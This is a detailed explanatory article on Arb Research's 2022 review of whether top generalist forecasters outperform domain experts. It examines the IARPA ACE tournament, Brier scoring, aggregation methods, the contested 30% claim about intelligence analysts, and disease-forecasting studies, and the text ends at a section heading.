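# Arb Research's 2022 review comparing top forecasters with domain experts

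## What did the review ask, and what did it conclude?

In March 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who had founded the research consultancy Arb the year before, posted a literature review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. They wanted to know whether the best generalist forecasters predict better than domain experts. Generalists put probabilities on events in many fields without being specialists in them, while domain experts have professional knowledge of the field a question is about, whether or not they practise forecasting. Leech and Yagudin (2022) found surprisingly few studies that compare the two groups, and little in those studies to support a large generalist advantage. They did not conclude that experts are better, only that the popular belief in a generalist advantage was much stronger than the evidence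 justified.

### The tournament behind the belief

Most of that belief goes back to a competition that the US intelligence community paid for. In 2010, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, launched a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). IARPA's statement of purpose, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, describes a search for techniques to "elicit, weight, and combine the judgments of many intelligence analysts". So IARPA wanted methods that analysts could use, and the volunteers who made the forecasts were closer to test subjects than to rivals of the analysts.

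From 2011 to 2015, five research teams competed at forecasting. Each team recruited volunteers, collected their probability estimates on roughly 100 questions a year and sent daily forecasts to an independent evaluator, according to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. The benchmark was the unweighted average of a group's forecasts. Every question had a clear-cut answer. The questions included whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012 and how low the price of Brent crude would fall between two dates, according to Barbara Mellers and Michael Horowitz in Good Authority.

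The Good Judgment Project, which Mellers led with her fellow psychologist Philip Tetlock, won easily. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best algorithms outperformed the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. It estimates that recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them in probability, and using teams and markets each improved performance by about 10%. The largest gain, 35% over unweighted averaging, came from better statistical methods for combining the forecasts. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together.

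The volunteers were better educated than the general public. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that they needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2%, 60 people, in five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters, a title that Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, has since given to others. In the second year, the original 60 had an average error score (lower is better) of 0.25 in the first week of a question, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone, and 0.07 against 0.26 in the last week.

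If the superforecasters had only been lucky, their accuracy should have faded, but it fell little, if at all. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports high accuracy two years running, across hundreds of questions. The research group AI Impacts reviewed the same work and found some decline, but noted that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the people and how much to the elite teams, since the top performers were all put in such teams. The label may have helped too, and Tetlock and colleagues planned experiments to find out how well superforecasters would have done if nobody had called them "super".

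All of these comparisons were between volunteers. The further conclusion that "generalists beat experts" came largely through the press. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *So You Think You're Smarter Than A CIA Agent* (2014), the reporter Alix Spiegel introduced Elaine Rich, a Maryland pharmacist who mostly just ran Google searches. Her team of superforecasters was reportedly 30% better than intelligence officers with classified information. Readers could easily conclude that a scored track record is a better guide than credentials to whose forecast to use. Jason Matheny, one of the officials who started the experiment, was more careful in the same story. He called the method a complement to existing intelligence work and expected that open sources would not be enough for some kinds of question.

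### Scoring a forecast

"30% better" means a 30% lower Brier score. The Brier score measures error as the squared gap between the probability a forecaster states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily, and it means forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

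Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because the original 1950 version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including the event not happening. On a yes-or-no question this doubles the score, so an 80% forecast scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. ACE used this version, so the superforecasters' scores of 0.25 and 0.07 are on this larger scale. AI Impacts calculates that a person who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.32 on it, which is equivalent to 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale.

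Even the project's leaders have got this wrong. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) writes out the two-part sum for a 60% forecast that came true and gives the answer as 0.16, but the sum comes to 0.32. Comparing raw scores from different papers therefore means little until the reader knows which scale each used. Percentage differences within a single study are safer, since the doubling cancels out. Even when the scales match, one set of questions may be easier than the other, which improves the scores of everyone who answers it.

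### One forecaster, an average and an aggregate

The forecasts in this literature mostly come from crowds, and how researchers combine them into a single number, which is called aggregation, matters a great deal. The simplest method is a simple average. The Good Judgment Project's formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then extremized the result, pushing it towards 0 or 1.

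The reasoning behind extremizing is sound. Suppose several people each hold a different piece of evidence, and each piece on its own justifies 70%. Someone who held all the pieces would be more confident than that, but averaging the individual answers still gives 70%. Mellers and colleagues' 2019 chapter describes the correction, which works on odds. A probability of 70% is odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. The formula takes the geometric mean of everyone's odds and raises it to a power that the researchers estimate from data. A power of 1 changes nothing. A power of about 2.6 turns 2.33 into 9, which is a probability of 90%. The government case study uses the same example, a 70% average that becomes 90%.

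To see what this does to a comparison, take two forecasters who give the same event 60% and 90%, and score them on the 0-to-1 scale in three ways:

| Competitor | Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two, picked at random | 60% or 90% | 0.085 on average | 0.585 on average |
| Simple average | 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| Extremized aggregate (power of 2) | 93% | 0.005 | 0.867 |

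Nobody in the example learns anything between the first row and the last. Whichever way the event turns out, the simple average has a lower squared error than a randomly chosen forecaster would have on average, which is a general property of squared errors. The extremized forecast is a gamble on any one question, but it does much better over many questions if crowds tend to be underconfident, as they did in the tournament.

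A prediction market is another way to get one probability from many people. Participants trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar share serves as a probability of 70%. In a prediction poll (Leech and Yagudin call it a prediction pool), people state their probabilities directly and a formula combines them. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll to forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers weighted the forecasts by how recent they were and by the forecasters' past performance, then recalibrated them.

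No superforecasters took part, as the lead author, Pavel Atanasov, explains in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. He says that a market gives skilled traders more influence as they earn more, and that the algorithm did the same for skilled forecasters in the polls. Random assignment makes this a strong result, and the result complicates any comparison of forecasters with experts. If the generalists' forecasts are combined with the weighted formula while the experts trade in a market, the generalists may well come out ahead even if both groups know exactly the same things.

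The popular story compared individuals, a pharmacist with a CIA agent. In a reply to the review, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of the company Good Judgment conceded that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in the study people usually cite.

### The claims, with the authors' confidence in each

Leech and Yagudin split the reputation of superforecasting into separate claims and give probabilities for some of them. They are 99% confident that forecasters beat the public, which they call almost trivial because people who take up forecasting care more about current affairs than most and put in more effort. They are 95% confident that forecasters beat simple statistical models.

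The third claim, that forecasters beat experts, gets no number. The authors split it up instead:

- *Forecasters against experts with classified information.* Here they hold, with 85% confidence, that the 30% figure rests on an unequal comparison. A market of forecasters did about as well as a market of intelligence analysts, and they add that polls generally beat markets as thinly traded as today's.
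- *Averaged forecasters against experts.* In the same study the forecasters' simple average did notably worse than the intelligence community.
- *Aggregated forecasters against experts.* Ideally a crowd of forecasters would face a crowd of experts. They found one study that managed it, an unpublished one on infectious disease, with a forecaster advantage of about 3%.

The second item is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts in that study traded in a market, and a market can beat a simple average even when the same sort of people supply the forecasts for both. A reader who discounts the forecasters' famous win because of its method should in fairness discount this loss too.

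The authors give much lower probabilities to two further conclusions. The first, at 33%, is that the bar for becoming a top forecaster may be low, so that expertise plus basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly is enough to match the best. They admit that this figure depends on what counts as low. They also mention the CSET Foretell tournament, where a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than that of the official "top forecaster" team. The second, at 40%, is that complex fields such as machine learning may reward expertise enough to justify recruiting practitioners who enjoy forecasting.

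Taken literally, both numbers mean the authors thought these conclusions were more likely wrong than right. The conclusions are hypotheses, and quoting them as the review's findings overstates them.

### Two weeks of searching

The review took 2.1 person-weeks, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, paid for it. Leech and Yagudin started with the Good Judgment Project, studies by the disease-forecasting researcher Tom McAndrew, and a project by the prediction-market company Hypermind with Johns Hopkins University. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "superforecasters", "wisdom of crowds" and "judgemental forecasting", combined with words like "comparison" and "experts". They found no studies funded by ACE, so they tried other IARPA programmes. They also searched a database of prediction markets, where they found markets on Hollywood films and US Supreme Court rulings,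 and looked at common subjects of prediction, such as sports, elections and the Oscars. They then followed references and authors from what they had found.

This is a sensible approach for a two-week project, but it is not a systematic review, in which reviewers set their search and inclusion rules in advance, record what they exclude and grade the remaining studies. Leech and Yagudin say their list of search terms is not exhaustive. They did not pool the results into a single estimate, and their percentages are personal degrees of belief.

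A review like this can check a citation well. If a famous claim rests on one study, and that study compared two different things, a careful reading of the study is enough to weaken the claim, however many other papers the search missed. Showing that good comparisons do not exist is much harder, because the search could easily have missed a study of doctors or economists that never used terms like "crowds" or "superforecasters". More searching could not have fixed the material itself either. Arb Research writes that the work was "heavily limited by lack of data", some of which nobody had collected and some of which was not available, and that the quality and transparency of the analyses it did find left much to be desired. Arb hoped that somebody would at least reanalyse the experimental data.

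Yagudin co-leads a forecasting group, Samotsvety, and both authors say they have seen that superforecasting is real. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they reported that their confidence in the forecaster advantage "took a hit" when they reviewed the evidence, although top forecasters still seemed to them slightly better than domain experts. Many of the studies did not control for the size of each crowd, whether both groups answered the same questions, or how often people updated their forecasts. The literature also had little evidence on whether top forecasters beat top experts. Comparing superforecasters with average experts doesn't answer that question, because only the superforecasters are, by definition, selected for accuracy.

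Readers of the original post had trouble seeing how the evidence led to the conclusions. In a comment, Stephen Clare welcomed the post as a correction to the idea that generalists are the most accurate source on almost any question, which had become "too much of a community shibboleth". But Clare could not tell which studies had most shaped the authors' views. The section headed "Summary" did not summarise the rest of the post but contained the only discussion of the conclusions, and Leech renamed it. The table of studies was in a separate document because the forum could not display it properly. Yagudin answered that the point about intelligence analysts rested mostly on the authors' reading of one 2015 study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, together with an appendix comparing markets and pools.

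## Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The study usually cited for the 30% figure compared a prediction market of intelligence analysts with a mixed pool of volunteers, only a few of whom were superforecasters, and it used a more powerful formula to combine the volunteers' forecasts. When both groups traded in markets, the volunteers' lead shrank to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant. But the superforecasters weren't in the volunteers' market, so that comparison doesn't refute the 30% claim either.

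### From a newspaper column to a study

The figure comes from David Ignatius's column "More Chatter Than Needed", published in *The Washington Post* on 1 November 2013. The column was mainly about National Security Agency surveillance, and Ignatius used the forecasting result to argue that more secret data does not necessarily produce better predictions. He wrote that the "top forecasters" had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. His only source was "a participant in the project". In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, said that somebody had leaked the result to Ignatius and that the intelligence community never denied it.

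Later writers attached the figure to a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. The company Good Judgment cited the paper on its website straight after Ignatius's figure, and a 2017 article by the leaders of the Good Judgment Project described it as showing that superforecasters beat analysts by roughly 30%. Goldstein and colleagues compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), a play-money market on a classified network. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people in total, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Its funding ran out in 2020, so nobody can now rerun the comparison.

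The dates don't fit. Goldstein's 139 questions ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than 20% of them (at most 27) had closed when the column appeared. They suggest Ignatius may have seen results from the previous year, but they don't know.

Another version of the claim fits that guess. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an account in which the project beat the analysts' market "by 25 or 30 percent", about as much as superforecasters were beating the project's own public market. If both margins are right, the two markets were about equally good.

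### How the winning method worked

In Goldstein's study the ICPM had an average error score of 0.23 and the project's best method had 0.15, which is 34.7% lower. The method was called All Surveys Logit. From the description that Leech and Yagudin quote, it worked roughly like this:

1. Take the most recent forecasts from a selection of the people who stated probabilities directly, leaving out those who traded in the project's market.
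2. Give more weight to people with accurate records, relevant expertise and favourable results on the psychological tests.
3. Combine the weighted forecasts into one probability. "Logit" means the logarithm of the odds, and methods of this type average the forecasts in that form.
4. Extremize the result.

The weights in such formulas can be very unequal. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the settings the project used a year later for its ordinary teams. The formula counted only the latest 20% of forecasts on a question and gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one.

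Goldstein and colleagues picked All Surveys Logit from about twenty methods after the results were in. Because luck helps decide which method comes first, this overstates the winner's accuracy. It can't have overstated it by much, since several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. Leech and Yagudin also found that the scoring rule rewarded people for overstating an event's probability on questions that could close early if the event happened. This flaw could have affected the volunteers' polls, but not the two markets, which rewarded traders under a different rule.

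The fourth step is the easiest to check by hand. Suppose the forecasters average 70% on a question and the formula is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 0.70 into 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. The squared error then falls from 0.09 to about 0.02 if the event happens, and rises from 0.49 to about 0.71 if it doesn't. The formula therefore lowers the average error only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time. If they happen 85% of the time, the average error falls from 0.150 to 0.128, a 15% improvement, although the forecasters' own predictions haven't changed. If they happen 70% of the time, as the crowd predicted, the formula makes the average error 10% worse.

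The power of 2 is only an illustration. Atanasov and colleagues give powers of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters in the project's last season, which would turn a 70% forecast into 78% and 75%, respectively.

The two groups' forecasts were combined differently. In their essay for the Institute for Progress, Leech and Yagudin explain that the formula weighted the amateurs by their past performance, while the market weighted the analysts by their current confidence.

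### The correction

The review originally said that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community in Goldstein's study. Within a day, a reader, Tim Oliver, objected that All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin first defended the wording by quoting the 2017 article, and argued that a method that selects and weights people by their records must perform at least as well as superforecasters. Oliver replied that the quoted sentence was a mistake.

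Oliver was right. On 8 March 2022 the authors decided to make the wording more precise and wrote to Good Judgment. On 14 March Yagudin reported that a company representative had confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The review now credits the win to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method". Yagudin added that the authors knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the ICPM. But in 2024 Atanasov and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, still cited Goldstein as evidence that elite forecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

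The correction means that the study can't support a claim about superforecasters in particular, but it doesn't obviously make the analysts look better. As Oliver pointed out, a pool made up mostly of ordinary volunteers is easier to beat than a pool of superforecasters, and the analysts' market still lost to it.

### Market against market

The fairest comparison in Goldstein's study is between the ICPM and the project's own market. The Institute for Progress essay puts the volunteers' advantage in that comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. In the comments, Leech tentatively guessed that the true difference between forecasters and analysts might be 0%.

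The 10% difference in Goldstein was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that there was no difference, because a gap of that size is hard to detect with 139 questions. In the same season, the project randomly assigned its traders to two kinds of market. Atanasov and colleagues found a 14% difference between them on 147 questions, which was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.024).

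That experiment also compared two kinds of market. In the order-book market, a trader had to find somebody willing to take the other side. The other market used an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it as people buy. In the project's version, buying 100 shares at an opening price of $50 pushed the price to $59.87. The order-book market scored 0.245 and the automated one 0.211, with the largest differences on questions that attracted few traders. The choice of trading software therefore changed the volunteers' score by more than the gap between volunteers and analysts in Goldstein's study.

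According to Leech and Yagudin, both markets in Goldstein's comparison used automated market makers, so this difference should not have biased the result. But the use of automated market makers weakens their point about polls beating thin markets, because they are designed to make thin markets work.

### People or formula?

Yagudin blamed the formula because All Surveys Logit did much better than the project's market, even though both drew on more or less the same people. If a change of formula helped the volunteers that much, it should have helped the analysts too. This is plausible, but in the year Goldstein studied, all the superforecasters worked in team polls. Their forecasts were therefore available to All Surveys Logit, which probably gave them a lot of weight because of their records, but were missing from the project's market.

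In the following season there were enough superforecasters to fill a market as well as a set of polling teams. Atanasov and colleagues scored all the groups on the same 136 questions (lower is better):

| How the forecasts were combined | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market with an automated market maker | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team poll, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

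Accuracy depended more on who was forecasting than on which system they used. Superforecasters beat ordinary forecasters by 20% in the markets and 23% in the polls with the full formula, even though the ordinary crowds were three times as large. Using these polls instead of markets improved scores by only 6% for ordinary forecasters and 10% for superforecasters, and the overall difference between the two systems was not significant (p = 0.13). The project mostly assigned ordinary forecasters to the systems at random, but many superforecasters chose their system or stayed with the one they knew, so the comparison between systems is less reliable for superforecasters.

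The claim that polls beat thin markets is therefore too broad. Polls won the earlier experiment against an order-book market, but the evidence that they beat automated markets is much weaker. Market prices may still miss some of what traders know. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), traders stated a probability before every trade, so the same people supplied both sets of forecasts. When combined by formula, the stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the prices, and using both was more accurate than using prices alone.

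Part of the remaining gap is easy to remove. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the superforecasters' market prices with the same power they used for the polls, the score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. Extremizing the ICPM's prices might have improved their score too.

In Goldstein's study, the volunteers' plain average did notably worse than the ICPM. The ordinary forecasters' column supports the earlier caution about that average, because it also shows a simple average doing worse than a market of similar people.

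In its reply to the review, Good Judgment defended the superforecasters with results from the same season. Its chief data scientist at the time had compared the superforecasters' market with All Surveys Logit and found no statistically significant difference. All Surveys Logit had beaten the ICPM by 34.7% a year earlier, so Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler call this the closest anyone can come to comparing a superforecaster market with the analysts' market.

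The argument is loose, because failing to find a difference between two methods does not show that they are equal, and its two halves come from different years and questions. However, a rough calculation from the other figures gives a similar result. If the project's ordinary market was 10% better than the ICPM, and a superforecaster market is 20% better than an ordinary one, a superforecaster market would be about 28% better than the ICPM. This treats an uncertain 10% as exact, so it cannot replace a measurement. Still, it suggests that the popular 30% figure could be roughly right for a crowd of superforecasters, even though the study cited for it did not establish it.

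Even a real 30 percent gap might not show how well analysts can forecast, because nobody had picked the ICPM's traders for accuracy. Volunteers who made at least 25 forecasts in a season also received a $250 gift certificate, an incentive the analysts lacked.

### Was the analysts' market a test of expertise?

Ruhl doubted that the comparison had much to do with experts. Intelligence analysts specialise, but the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so a trader on the ICPM might have been a Horn of Africa specialist guessing the price of the rouble. Traders chose their own questions, and some may have kept to their fields, while others may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. Outsiders don't know which was more common, and much of the information about the market is classified.

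Ruhl's other objection was that analysts may have given secret information too much weight. In experiments, people give more weight to information when they believe it is secret, whether or not it is any better. Analysts who relied too heavily on classified reports could have made worse forecasts than their knowledge justified, and the comparison would then reflect this bias more than forecasting skill. The hypothesis is reasonable, and Goldstein and colleagues listed it among possible explanations, along with pay and aggregation, but their study could not separate these explanations. Leech accepted the general point and said the review was only "resetting the table", because people had been using Goldstein as strong evidence that forecasters beat experts.

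A better test of expertise would use what specialists write in their own fields. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tried this with 41 intelligence reports, each reflecting the consensus of several leading analysts of its subject. They drew 99 questions from the reports and posted them on the ICPM. The reports used phrases like "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts who did not trade in the market read them and estimated the probabilities they implied.

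The market was more accurate. Its probabilities were on average 0.302 away from the outcome, compared with 0.416 for the reports. The traders had later news, since the questions went up between 13 and 237 days after a report appeared. But the market's lead was smallest where the delay was longest, and it remained when the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events, so better information probably doesn't explain all of it.

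The weak point is the readers. Before opening a report, each of them had to give a personal forecast on the same question, and Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that they could not then put it out of their minds. The readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also produced the most accurate readings of the reports, with an almost perfect correlation of 0.98, although that is a correlation across only five people. Mandel then compared the market with the readers' personal forecasts, which Stastny and Lehner had not done (scores are on the 0-to-1 scale):

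| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.188 |
| Individual analysts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What the analysts took the report to imply | 0.252 |
| Individual analysts, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Working alone, the analysts did about as well as the market. After reading the reports, they did somewhat better than the market, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

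Stastny and Lehner replied that a correlation between readers' personal forecasts and the forecasts they inferred from the reports does not by itself show bias. If someone predicts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies down a weather site's predictions, the two lists will correlate closely because summer is warmer than winter in both. To allow for this, they compared each reader's personal forecasts with other readers' interpretations of the reports. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same person, and they estimated that bias accounted for roughly 12% of the variation. They also denied that a phrase like "fair chance" has a correct numerical value, since their study had measured the reports as readers understood them.

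This is a good answer on bias, but it doesn't address Mandel's finding about the personal forecasts. If an experienced analyst working alone could match the ICPM, the market was not gaining much accuracy from its crowd, at least on these questions. Beating it would then be rather weak evidence for a claim about the best that intelligence analysts can do. Five readers are too few to settle that, and Mandel wanted a proper trial in which analysts and the market answer the same questions, with some of the analysts giving numerical probabilities from the start.

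## How do skilled forecasters and experts compare in other fields?

Outside intelligence work, the best evidence comes from a contest on infectious disease, where proven forecasters did about 3% better than health professionals. That result is unpublished. Most other studies in this debate leave out either experts or skilled forecasters.

### A contest in disease forecasting

From January 2019 to March 2020, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran a forecasting contest on a platform built by Hypermind, a prediction-market company. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) reports that 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many US states would have high levels of flu. The organisers advertised mainly to people who work on disease, and 54% of participants were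 public-health professionals, while another 15% had worked elsewhere in health. Hypermind also invited forecasters it had vetted over several years on its political and business market, and 132 of them joined. Only 11 of the 132 had a health background, 5 of them as public-health professionals, so the two groups barely overlapped.

Five of the top ten finishers were vetted forecasters. Seven of the ten had a health background, including all five who weren't vetted, and the winner was both a public-health professional and a vetted forecaster. About 4% of the vetted forecasters reached the top ten, compared with about 1% of everyone else. Part of that gap may be explained by how many questions people answered. Participants earned points each day their forecast on a question beat the median forecast, so a good forecaster who answered more questions finished higher.

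How the organisers combined the forecasts mattered a great deal. These are the error scores (lower is better) on the 54 questions that opened after the vetted forecasters could join:

| Forecast | Error score | Individuals who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every possible answer | 0.465 | About half |
| Simple average of everyone | 0.331 | 6 |
| Simple average of the latest 30% of forecasts | 0.276 | 3 |
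| Full formula, with weights and extremizing | 0.245 | None |

The median participant scored 0.465, the same as chance, although more than two thirds had a health background. The full formula had 26% less error than the simple average.

The published paper does not score the health professionals and the vetted forecasters as separate crowds. For that comparison, Sell and colleagues refer to a manuscript in preparation, and the data are not public. Leech and Yagudin found a forecaster advantage of about 3% in this unpublished extension. Citing a talk from Hypermind, they add in a later Institute for Progress essay that people who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best.

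The 3% gap could easily be luck. The contest had 61 questions, and the 217 "forecasting problems" mentioned in the essay are the possible answers to those questions. In the intelligence study, even a 10% gap on 139 questions was not statistically significant.

The contest's design may also have hidden a larger difference between the two groups. Once participants had made a first forecast on a question, the platform showed them the average of the latest 30% of forecasts, which was more accurate than all but three participants. They could then move their own forecasts towards it, which would make the two groups look more alike. The experts had also chosen to enter a forecasting contest, and Leech and Yagudin acknowledge that this might understate the forecasters' advantage, because experts who volunteer to forecast are probably better at it than those who don't.

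The finding about people with both backgrounds is even less certain. If the extension used the same categories as the published paper, that group had at most 11 members. The essay takes the result as a sign that training experts in forecasting makes them better than generalists, but these people had spent years on Hypermind's market and passed its vetting, so they may have been unusually good to begin with.

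### What the COVID-19 studies compared

The pandemic produced several studies of expert forecasts. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public in April 2020. They asked for four numbers as of the end of that year:

| Question | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome |
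|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | About 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |

The first outcome is a count, and the other three depend on fatality rates that a team at Imperial College London estimated in October 2020. The experts were closer on every question, but they were badly overconfident. For each question, people also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would have contained three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average and the public's 0.5. Among the most numerate quarter of the public, the average was 0.7.

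The study by Recchia and colleagues is good evidence that experts forecast better than the public, which few people doubted. Almost half of the experts were statisticians, only 19 were epidemiologists, and the laypeople were not chosen for forecasting skill. The researchers say they would not conclude that experts untrained in forecasting do better than large groups of practised forecasters.

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) studied a more specialised panel of 41 infectious disease modellers. The panel took 13 weekly surveys between February and May 2020, with about 19 members responding each week. The unweighted average of their forecasts ranked in the more accurate half of the individual forecasts 36 times out of 44. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel put the chance of more than 250,000 US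 deaths by the end of the year at about 45%. Its central estimates ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, still below the actual toll of about 337,000. The study had no group of skilled forecasters. It compared the panel with a hypothetical "unskilled forecaster" who, on many of the questions, spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that any expert had named.

Other studies compared forecasters with computer models instead of experts. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) combined forecasts collected in the first half of 2021 from 404 users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two public forecasting sites, and compared the result with an ensemble of up to 48 models. The crowd was more accurate on three of six forecasts of cases and four of six forecasts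 of deaths, so the two were about equally good. Experts in disease built many such models, but the comparison did not test the experts' own judgement.

In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), McAndrew, Codi and colleagues invited 16 experts to join the same Metaculus crowd but did not score them separately. In *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing of a COVID-19 vaccine*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu pooled predictions from trained forecasters and vaccine experts.

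Direct comparisons are few and small. Recchia and colleagues describe one from May 2020, on US COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year. The median forecast was 256,000 from McAndrew and Reich's experts and 197,000 from Metaculus. Both were too low, and the experts were closer. Both 80% ranges contained the outcome, but Metaculus's was much narrower, at 120,000 to 460,000 against the experts' 118,000 to 1.2 million. Metaculus scores better by about a quarter under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's rule for such forecasts, which rewards narrow ranges as well as accurate medians.

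The results also changed from survey to survey. An informal EA Forum analysis, *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*, found the experts broadly ahead of Metaculus in the first survey that allowed a direct comparison, though not by much. The Institute for Progress essay reports that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts overall at predicting US cases and deaths. All these questions concern one epidemic in one country, and a forecaster who misjudged how fast it spread would have got many of them wrong, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

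### Tetlock's "dilettantes" and the prediction games

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* is probably the best-known source for the idea that amateurs can match experts. Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over almost 20 years. According to Collins's summary of the book, the typical expert had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. The experts barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance, and they were no more accurate inside their own field than outside it.

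In April 2022 Leech went back to Tetlock's book to see whether it could help with the review's question. The main experiment compared experts with PhDs in an area with PhD-level experts from outside that precise area, though Leech had remembered the book as showing that top generalists match experts. Tetlock called the second group "dilettantes" but did not define the word until the last appendix. The real amateurs in the study were Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts.

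So the book is evidence that extra specialisation adds little to the accuracy of people who are already highly trained. It can't show how experts compare with people picked for their forecasting record because, as Yagudin pointed out, nobody had identified any skilled amateurs at the time. The Institute for Progress essay still opens with the claim that experts did no better than "dilettantes", without explaining who they were.

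The film and Supreme Court prediction games in the review are weak tests of expertise. In one term of FantasySCOTUS, an online league where players predict the Court's rulings, 5,000 members made more than 11,000 predictions on 81 cases, and the top-ranked players got over 75% right (Reason, 2011). But the Court has historically reversed about 70% of the decisions it reviews, so a player could get close to 75% by always predicting a reversal. And with several thousand players, some of those ranked at the top afterwards will have been lucky.

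Blackman (2011), in *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog*, compared the league's combined predictions on 14 cases with those of one expert, Tom Goldstein of the legal site SCOTUSblog. The crowd was right in 11 of the 14 cases (79%), and Goldstein was right in 9 of the 12 he predicted (75%). Blackman, who founded the league, called the comparison small and informal. For films, Goel, Reeves and colleagues, in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared markets with polls and statistical models but did not include experts.

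### Does evidence without superforecasters count?

Warren Hatch, the chief executive of Good Judgment, objected that most of the research in the review does not include superforecasters. Hatch also rejected treating forecasters and experts as competitors and said the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together.

Hatch is right about the studies. Hypermind's vetted forecasters were skilled, but they had not gone through the Good Judgment Project's selection process, and Leech and Yagudin say in a footnote that they are unsure how good these forecasters are. Most users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open have not gone through any selection process. Since superforecasters were about 20% more accurate than ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's markets, they might well have beaten the health professionals by more than 3%.

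No one has tested that possibility, though. The objection also weakens the popular claim that superforecasters beat experts at least as much as it weakens the review, because that claim has little evidence behind it if hardly any studies compare the two groups.

### How hard is it to become a top forecaster?

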